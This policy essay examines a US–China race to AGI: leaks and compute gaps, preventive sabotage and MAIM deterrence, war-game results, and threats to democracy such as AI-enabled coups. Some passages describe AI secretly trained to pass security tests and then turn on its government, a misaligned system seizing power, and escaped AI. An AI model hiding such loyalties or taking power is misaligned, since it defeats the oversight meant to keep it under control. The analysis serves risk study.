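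Distillation is a way to copy a model without breaking into its developer's systems. Another developer asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but much cheaper to make. Companies find distillation hard to prevent because the answers are what they sell. A government could prevent it by keeping its best model secret, but would then lose much of the economic benefit of wide use.

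Some developers publish their models' weights. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of about four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model when it came out, but found that it lagged behind the leading American models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

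These leaks weaken the selfish case for racing, because the racing state pays for the development and takes on the danger while its rival gets much of the result. Theft could also spread the danger, since a thief might run the model without its developer's safeguards. But leaks also make restraint harder, because two governments that agreed to stop would still have to worry about everyone else who could get hold of nearly the same technology.

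### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

Other measures suggest a closer contest. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The newest figure, from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), is around 3% in October, though China Daily is state-run. A small gap can be misleading. If one model fails 4% of a test and another fails 7%, they are only three points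 apart, but the second fails almost twice as often.

The gap also depends on the task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a turning point. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found it significantly worse than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks, which matter more in a conflict. All these comparisons would also miss a stronger model that a company had not released.

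The American lead in hardware is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. There is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the site's cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power its computers could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

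Hardware limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. Amodei imagines 50 million AI workers in one data centre. A country that stole the model but had only 7% as much computing power could run about 3.5 million of them. Each would be as clever as the originals, but together they would do far less research in a month.

Comparing single sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The main constraint is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that this gives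 China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times what Horinger has, and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Foreign suppliers could cut off that access in a crisis.

The United States therefore has a short lead in models, which shrinks as knowledge leaks, and a long lead in chips, which is harder to steal. Much of the chip lead comes from export controls, so if a decisive advantage requires a long lead, the United States could protect the more durable part of its lead without racing. China might find this no more reassuring than a race, since the same chips would let the United States pull ahead quickly if it later decided to race.

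### What remains if the advantage is not decisive

If AGI would not let either state dominate the other, the main reason to race disappears, but so does much of the fear that critics of racing need to justify a demanding agreement. Fearon sees less reason for any extreme measure. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and suggests that the United States and China might cooperate to prevent that, under a far narrower agreement than one to forgo AGI.

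A lesser advantage could still be worth having. Fearon thinks AI might help a state seize territory that its nuclear rival does not consider vital, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. These are reasons to compete in military AI, and perhaps to put more effort into adopting it than into reaching AGI first, but they are poor reasons to accept a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

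Loss of control would remain a danger, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and an escaped AI would have none. But if the need for factories and institutions slows a state's efforts to turn AI into power, it would slow an escaped AI too. The danger of a state gaining a lasting advantage and the danger from an escaped AI should therefore shrink together, though not necessarily at the same rate, because an AI could kill a great many people without being able to conquer a nuclear power.

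In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal rivals would keep a joint pause if the harm from losing control were at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Halving the winner's advantage lowers that threshold to about 0.3, so a pause could hold even if losing control would also be much less harmful than people feared. But the model leaves out the economic growth and medical advances that a state would give up by pausing, and these matter more once neither state fears domination.

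No government can be sure whether AI will defeat nuclear deterrents. Amodei argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrents surviving, which is a reason to take even a small chance of Chinese domination seriously. A government that accepts this reasoning must also take seriously a small chance of losing control of its own AI. China, reasoning the same way, may decide that even a small chance of American domination is worth fighting to prevent.

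## How a race could provoke sabotage or war, and whether deterrence could prevent it

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens, because it may be too weak to do so afterwards. Scholars of international relations call this a preventive attack. The state could use missiles, but it could also attack its rival's data centres, chip factories, power supply or AI models through computer networks, or threaten, bribe or kill the people who build them.

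### Why the state that is behind might strike

Suppose China thinks an American project has a 60% chance of leading to lasting American domination, which China counts as a loss of 100. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 60. A missile strike would have a 50% chance of stopping the project, which cuts the expected loss from domination to 30, but it would carry a 10% chance of nuclear war, which China counts as a loss of 200. The risk of war adds 20, for a total of 50, so China should strike. If China put the chance of American domination at only 30%, it would expect to lose 30 by waiting and 35 by striking, so it should wait. The two options are equal at 40%.

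Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the result depends on what China believes, whether or not it is true. Even if James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, a government that expects to lose its deterrent may attack to save it. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

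The leading state may also want to attack. Once it had AGI, it could strike to stop its rival from catching up, a possibility Mueller raises, citing work by his RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. A rival that expected this would have another reason to strike early.

A race could also lead to war in less deliberate ways. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have only rough measures of what an AI system can do, so two rivals might each expect to win a war. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its military networks. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

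### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had progressed, or expected to win the race itself. They think none of these conditions would hold.

Critics of racing argue that if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race, since the case for racing assumes that China is racing too. But Washington might expect China to notice in a few years and want to finish before then. Even so, a large American project would very likely alert China, especially when its supporters write publicly about military superiority.

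Secrecy looks no more promising. A rival could notice the enormous amounts of electricity, equipment and chips that a superintelligence project would need, and where prominent researchers had gone. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked, despite wartime secrecy. A state might be able to hide how close it was to finishing, because a data centre's activity is easier to conceal than the building, but a rival that could see only the building might assume the project was nearly complete.

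If Chinese spies can get into the project, China can copy its results and keep up, so the United States gains little by racing. But security strong enough to keep them out gives China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security would probably concentrate the project in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

If China instead thinks it can win, it would have less reason to attack, but only because the race was so close that either side would risk losing by being careful.

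Mueller suggests that China might also hold off attacking because it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it needed, and try to make better use of it. China might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' premise that whoever comes second will be dominated, which rules out a rival content to come second. Real governments may not accept that premise. The danger of a preventive attack is greatest if China's leaders accept it, as the Americans keenest to race do.

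### Whether a nuclear power would take the risk

An attack on the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which China would fear at least as much as American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might expect a limited attack, with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, to lead only to a limited war, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They point out that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This shows that such an attack is conceivable but is weak evidence that China would choose one, and they acknowledge that Chinese policy is hard to predict.

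Mueller is less worried about a large attack. The American AI industry is so big and spread out that a few low-casualty strikes would not cripple it, and no country could bomb it anonymously. He thinks major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because everyone can see how much damage they would do. In 2025 he, Burdette and two colleagues published an article on six ways AI could cause the next big war and why it probably won't.

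Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Suppose a covert cyberattack has only a 10% chance of stopping the American project but a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war. On the scale used earlier, the attack adds 4 to China's expected loss and removes a tenth of the expected loss from American domination. China should therefore attack if it puts the chance of domination above 40%, the same threshold as for the missile strike, because the lower risk of war offsets the lower chance of success.

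A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden. A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a known attacker either. Mueller, citing a 2025 commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If the United States lost SpaceX's Colossus 2 and destroyed China's Horinger data centre in return, it would lose about 14 times as much computing power as China. A threat of heavier punishment avoids this problem, but the attacker may doubt that the United States would risk a wider war to carry it out.

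The alternative to deterrence is to protect the targets or to make the rival less afraid. Protection works even if nobody can identify the attacker, but the defender has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender missed. Reassurance might include joint research or a promise to share the benefits of AGI. But China would have to believe the promise, and it would judge the United States more by its actions than its words.

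The most likely danger is covert sabotage rather than a bombing campaign. Sabotage could still lead to war if the victim blamed a country, rightly or wrongly, and felt it had to respond.

### What happened in simulated races

Katzke and Futerman cite Intelligence Rising, a war game in which the state that is losing often attacks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 plays of the game between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

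Each turn covers two years, in which a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its AI research among projects. The teams choose without knowing one another's moves, and can keep some of their own secret even afterwards. A facilitator decides what happens. Teams also compete for money and for military, cyber and diplomatic power. The game heads towards "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI, and a team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

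In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attackers were typically a government and companies from its own country. Many used cyberattacks, some fought conventional wars, and a few used nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and it gave the survivors a strong reason to rush.

Players sometimes attacked a leader that had taken safety seriously, because they feared it would permanently impose its values on them. A leader's care about safety may therefore not be enough to reassure its rivals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that success depended on states agreeing beforehand to protect each other's independence, whichever of them reached advanced AI first. They admit that it is hard to see what would stop the winner from breaking such an agreement.

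Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial AI research chose to cheat. Games often went better when players paused before reaching AGI. But no team with the finished system delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

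These results are suggestive, but they can't show how often real governments would attack. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching exercise, and its designers deliberately made AI progress fast in the game. The three facilitators who supplied the findings had helped design the game, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 plays. Most players were Europeans or North Americans, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Players also don't suffer the consequences of a nuclear war they start. Even so, many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so, and knowing about the dangers didn't reliably make them cautious.

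### The danger to Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so China could damage the American AI industry by attacking Taiwan, without striking the United States. In about a third of the most recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and China invaded to seize the factories of TSMC, which makes the chips. The invasion set American companies back significantly, and sometimes helped China if it could get the factories running again.

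In the games, losing these chips slowed AI down but didn't stop it. An invasion would be a poor way to halt a project that was months from completion, since American data centres would still have the chips they had already installed. It would do more harm to a rival several years from its goal. The danger to Taiwan could therefore rise long before anyone was close to superintelligence, as governments became convinced that computing power would decide the race. American export controls may add to the danger, because the less access China has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it loses if the factories stop working.

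China has reasons to want Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, so an AI race would add to an existing danger of war. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions, even if AI had played no part in starting the war.

### Using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could stop states from racing to superintelligence. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, forecasts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. It predicts that they will stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured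 AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

A rival would have reason to intervene whether or not it expected the project to succeed, because a builder that kept control of its superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and losing control would put everyone in danger. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which a state allows recursive self-improvement with very little human oversight. They think even the state's allies would be alarmed.

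A state would escalate its response in steps, first spying on the project and then secretly interfering with its training runs. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. At each step the other side would have a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain these steps to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want enough transparency for rivals to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance.

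If both states can sabotage each other's projects, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so neither has much reason to begin one. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that the great powers are already close to this situation, but that keeping it stable will require care.

Unlike mutual restraint, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no agreement. China wouldn't have to trust an American promise, since it could act on what its own spies found. Each state could also keep developing AI until its rival felt threatened.

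The threat of sabotage could nevertheless make an agreement easier to reach. In the first row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose sabotage were reliable enough to make a one-sided race worth 2 to each side, the same as a mutual race. If its rival held back, a state would then get 3 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If its rival raced, it would get 2 either way. Holding back would therefore never be the worse choice, even for a state that didn't trust its rival.

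### Why the threat might fail

Delaney had criticised the idea in April 2025 with Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue, among other things, that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider such aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security establishments will understand the stakes. They may be right about the intelligence agencies, but political leaders would have to approve an attack and may take longer to convince.

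David Abecassis shares this objection and examines MAIM's other assumptions in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, though Abecassis writes only for himself. He compares MAIM with the international moratorium that MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed in 2023, which its members would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. Such threats work only if AI passes through some stage that outsiders can detect, and if stopping a project at that stage prevents the development of AI smarter than people.

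It is hard to say what stage of AI development would justify sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an intelligence recursion can begin gradually. AI already does part of the research at companies such as Anthropic, and nobody has said how much it would have to take over before China was entitled to sabotage the work. A threat can deter without an exact trigger, and Mueller observes that a precise red line may encourage a rival to go right up to it. But if the line is vague, a state might be attacked for work it thought its rival would tolerate.

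Even a clear line would be useless if rivals couldn't tell when a state had crossed it. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. Companies also withhold their most revealing evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Spies could fill some of the gaps, and theft of AI secrets was among the most common events in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran. But as governments protect their models better against theft, their rivals can see less and become more likely to attack by mistake or too late.

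Stopping a project may be harder than detecting it. A large data centre is an easy target, but a state that expected an attack could spread its computers over many sites, some in allied countries. It could also store copies of its models elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to rebuild the models if the copies were lost. Sabotage might therefore delay a project by only a few months. If each attack caused a three-month delay, a rival would have to attack four times a year, and the two states would in effect be fighting a permanent low-level war.

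The punishment is also much milder than in nuclear deterrence, because a state whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project, while one that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities. If sabotage worked 70% of the time, a state that wanted dominance would have a 30% chance of getting past it and might think the attempt worthwhile. Sabotage has to be very reliable to deter such a state, unless the state also fears that the conflict will spread.

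Measures that limit the conflict can weaken that fear. Building data centres far from cities would save lives, but it would also make attacking them more tempting. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of putting likely targets near civilians so that an attacker expects a more violent response. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the industry has many duplicate parts and mostly belongs to private companies.

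An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence will fail because the first state to deploy AGI wins everything. Each state would therefore rush to deploy an unfinished, unsafe system before its rival could. The essay calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the danger but fear losing the race more. It concludes that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational, because that risk is shared while only the winner gets the prize.

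That conclusion doesn't follow for a state that wants to survive, since an unsafe system would harm it along with everyone else. But the essay is right about the pressure to finish quickly, and the threat of sabotage could add to it, because a state that expects an attack has a reason to hurry and to hide its work.

MAIM might still discourage an open and very large bid for superintelligence, like the Manhattan Project that some Americans have called for. It is much less likely to stop a gradual effort spread across several companies. But racing remains risky for a state even if MAIM fails to deter it, because sabotage can still damage its project or start a war.

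### Shortening the dangerous period, or surviving it

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger comes from the uncertain period before AGI, when states must guess what their rivals can do and how they would react. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to guess wrong. She would shorten it and make progress visible through published tests, information about models and estimates of the computing power developers use.

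Kreps also expects AGI to help. Leaders could use it to simulate a crisis and predict how a rival might interpret a blockade, or how sanctions might affect the economy. Governments and companies could build their own systems but test them with common methods. Rivals might then agree on the probable consequences of an action even if they disagreed about much else.

Kreps's argument depends more on transparency than on speed, and a race tends to reduce transparency. She concedes that a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. Openness also reassures a rival only if it reveals nothing alarming. If China learned that the United States was six months from an AI that could disable its nuclear weapons, it would know how long it had left to attack. Miles Brundage, who considers speed itself dangerous, warns in the same collection that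 a state in that position might feel it had to strike first.

Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives within the next few years, as the heads of the leading companies expect, the uncertain period will be much shorter than she feared. States will also have less time to set up the common tests and simulations that were supposed to make a fast transition safe.

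*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely, however it happens, rather than try to win the race or slow AI down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy draws on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

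Defences that let a state survive its rival's lead address the fear that drives both racing and preventive attack. A state with such defences would not have to reach AGI first, or strike to prevent its rival from doing so. It could also build them alone, without trusting anyone. This approach seems most promising if AGI's military effects arrive slowly enough for defences to keep up, and least promising if a superintelligence could overwhelm them all within weeks.

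Protecting AI projects also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on each state's projects remaining vulnerable. Mueller argues in his earlier chapter that protecting data centres threatens other countries much less than building missiles does, which is true of ordinary AI. But if China believed that an American data centre was about to produce a decisive advantage, it would see better protection as a shield around a weapon. The United States could avoid some of this conflict by protecting its nuclear forces, communications and power grid first, which would help it survive a Chinese lead without making an American one harder to stop.

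Neither Kreps's proposal nor the Rideout strategy would slow AI development, so neither would give developers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

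## How winning could undermine the winner's own political order

Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would probably not survive what most advocates of racing would call a victory for democracy, in which the United States avoids a war, keeps control of its AI and reaches superintelligence first. If an AI could defeat any rival's army, the few people who gave it orders would also have the upper hand over the American army, police and courts. Everyone else would have to hope that those people were competent and well-meaning.

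An AI that could read everyone's messages, plan arrests and fly armed drones would be much more useful for governing people than a nuclear bomb is. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and no president used the bomb to take over the country, but it would have been of little use for governing. A dictator can't collect taxes or arrest opponents by threatening to destroy the country's own cities.

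### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Rulers depend on people to carry out their orders. Jordan Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that institutions often avoid breaking the law because their employees might refuse to take part or might tell the public, and that most soldiers would never fire on civilians. In May 1989, for example, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. Other officers obeyed, so such refusals don't always prevent a massacre. But if obedient AI did all the work, there would be no employees or soldiers to refuse orders or alert the public.

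A plot that needs fewer people is much less likely to be exposed by one of them. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that none does is about 8%. If AI reduced the number of officers needed to five, that chance would rise to about 77%.

In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy. A president or general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Developers could secretly train AI to serve them, so that military robots would pass every security test and then turn on the government after the army had deployed them. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole access to the best AI and use its skill at hacking, persuasion,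 strategy and weapons design to gain power before anyone else caught up.

None of these routes requires an AI that can defeat a foreign nuclear power. Plotters in Washington would only need their own country's forces to obey them or stand aside; they wouldn't have to find China's submarines. So even if James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, the danger at home would remain, and it could come with AGI rather than superintelligence. A country that automated its army slowly, without racing anyone, could still face this danger, but a race makes it worse by leaving less time for safeguards.

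People in the industry have worried about this for years. The political scientist Andy Hall, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), recalls that in 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued against a company structure that would let Elon Musk "become a dictator" if he chose to.

A coup could also make loss of control over AI more likely. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust the AI and could not easily also use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If the system instead handed power to the plotter, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked, but the outcome would still be bad for the people under the plotter's rule.

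### Secrecy and the narrowing of command

Constitutions protect people partly by dividing power. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, published on Free Systems, Hall recalls that the Greek scholar Polybius credited Rome's stability to its consuls, senate and assemblies, each of which could check the others. James Madison wanted the same for the United States, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". In the AI Frontiers version of their argument, Katzke and Futerman ask how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled superintelligence, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it. The agency's first leaders might be benevolent, but one corrupt official or a sophisticated hack could give someone else control of the system.

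Katzke and Futerman draw on *Bounding Power ~∞*, a 2024 article in which Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh consider whether republican constitutions could restrain superintelligence. Deudney and Singh find it hard to believe in effective limits on such a large source of power. Without such limits, the best hope might be an enlightened despot, which the American founders set out to avoid.

A race would also encourage the government to develop superintelligence in secret, without public input. During the Second World War, most members of Congress did not know what the Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. That secrecy kept the bomb from the enemy, but similar secrecy about AGI would also keep most outsiders from checking whose orders the system obeyed and whether it had hidden loyalties.

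Command has already begun to narrow somewhat in the United States, according to policy writer Anton Leicht's summer 2026 essay *Locked Down*. Before any law gave it clear authority, the administration told OpenAI to delay releasing a series of models. It also put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took the model off the market until Anthropic convinced officials that the model was safe enough. By Leicht's account, an executive order lets the National Security Agency decide which models concern national security and gives the government about four weeks with a new model before its release. The administration then declined to publish its framework for access to the most advanced AI.

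Leicht thinks the officials faced real security problems and were neither "Machiavellian nor malicious". But he worries that once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are right. Congress has done little to counter this. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird calls Congress unprepared and wants it to set up a bipartisan commission, as it did after the Cold War and the attacks of September 11.

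### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that led to the clearest test so far of whether a company can refuse to let its government use AI in certain ways. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

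Talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. President Trump banned the company's products across the government. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge struck down one of the designations in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban.

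But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the charge of retaliation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

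The dispute shows that the government can punish a company severely for keeping limits on its AI. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans illegally, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic also objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered AI not yet reliable enough for them. Courts could also still rule against the president, as one did.

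The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the army fights. A company that could veto military operations would hold a great deal of unaccountable power. Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), considers private control the greater danger, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view. If AI could be used to dominate a country, both concerns would be justified.

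The appeals court's reasoning also raises a problem for anyone trying to prevent a coup. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But the court accepted the Pentagon's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The ability to refuse orders makes an AI safer in a coup but less dependable in a war, and a government in a race is likely to give priority to dependability in war.

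### What China's leaders would gain and fear

*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the United States cannot beat China at centralisation, because an authoritarian system is built for it and "pays no domestic price for it". The second claim is largely true of elections and courts, since the Communist Party has no independent ones to lose, but it overlooks the people near the top of the party, who could lose a great deal.

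Regime insiders are a greater threat to autocrats than ordinary citizens are. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. China's army serves the Communist Party rather than the state, but party leaders still can't take its loyalty for granted. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces, for what it called serious breaches of discipline and suspected crimes.

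AGI could strengthen a Chinese leader's hold on power or greatly weaken it. Loyal AI systems could watch the generals, censor the internet and replace soldiers who might refuse orders. But engineers would have to build these systems and officers would have to install them, and any of them might secretly make the systems loyal to someone else. A leader with a completely obedient army would also no longer need the support of colleagues, so they would have reason to resist while they still could.

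Private companies are probably a smaller threat to the Chinese Communist Party than to an American government. In November 2020, less than two weeks after Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulators, they stopped Ant Group, the financial company he founded, from selling shares to the public. A company nearing AGI could expect much stricter supervision. This would protect the party from the company, but it would give even more power to the officials supervising it.

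This account infers the party's interests from how autocracies work, and Chinese leaders may see them differently. If they are confident of keeping AI loyal, they may see it only as a support for their rule. The danger at home is therefore a weaker reason for restraint in China than in the United States. An agreement would have to rest mainly on dangers that both governments fear, such as war and loss of control.

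### Whether law and divided control could contain the danger

Proponents of racing can answer that the United States has institutions made for this problem. Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". *AI-enabled coups* proposes more specific safeguards. Developers should forbid their models to help anyone seize power, audit them for secret loyalties, and share access to their best systems with several parties. Governments should set rules for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies supplied the army's AI, for example, a plotter who controlled one of them would still lack control of the other two.

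Leicht would also keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and build up independent organisations that can test models better than the intelligence agencies can. He wants Congress to act soon, even if a later law would be better written, because laws passed in a crisis tend to give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after September 11.

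Most of these measures need political will more than new science. Audits are an exception, because a secret loyalty is as hard to find as any other goal an AI hides. Dividing control also carries risks, because more competing teams usually means less caution and more places from which China could steal a model. A government that believed it was six months ahead would be tempted to put everything into one secret project and leave the safeguards until later. The safeguards are therefore a good answer to the claim that AGI must destroy democracy, but they do much less to justify racing to build it.

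### Whether a democracy's victory would still be better

Another reply accepts the danger but argues that losing the race could be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that liberal democracies are much less likely to misuse a decisive advantage, and might leave other countries alone or spread democracy to them. Even a damaged American democracy might be better than worldwide rule by the Chinese Communist Party, which already lacks most of the restraints that Americans would risk losing.

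This is a good reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but a state deciding whether to race also has to consider mutual restraint. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race, and American democracy has a 60% chance of surviving the victory. Racing then gives democracy a 42% chance of surviving. Suppose also that democracy survives if both states hold back and is lost if China cheats. Restraint then protects it better if China is more than 42% likely to hold back. If American democracy were certain to survive a victory, China would have to be more than 70% likely to hold back. The risk that victory would end American democracy therefore makes a less reliable agreement worth accepting.

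The figures are only illustrative, and they depend on the assumptions that a Chinese victory would always end American democracy and that a dictatorship in Washington would be no worse than one in Beijing. Americans might prefer their own dictator, but if he no longer needed soldiers, workers or taxpayers, he could be just as hard to remove as a Chinese one.

### The powers that restraint would need

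Restraint could also threaten freedom. To keep a promise not to build AGI, a government would have to monitor how its companies used their computers and stop some of those uses. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI could lead either to a despotic state with greater powers of surveillance and control, or to a state too weak to stand up to private groups that have AGI. A government that enforced a ban harshly might avoid that weakness but become despotic.

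As long as advanced AI needs enormous data centres, inspectors enforcing a ban on AGI can concentrate on a small number of buildings and companies, without reading private messages. If better methods allowed a small group to build AGI with ordinary computers, enforcement would require much wider surveillance. A long ban would put more strain on civil liberties than a short one, because it would leave more time for such methods to be developed.

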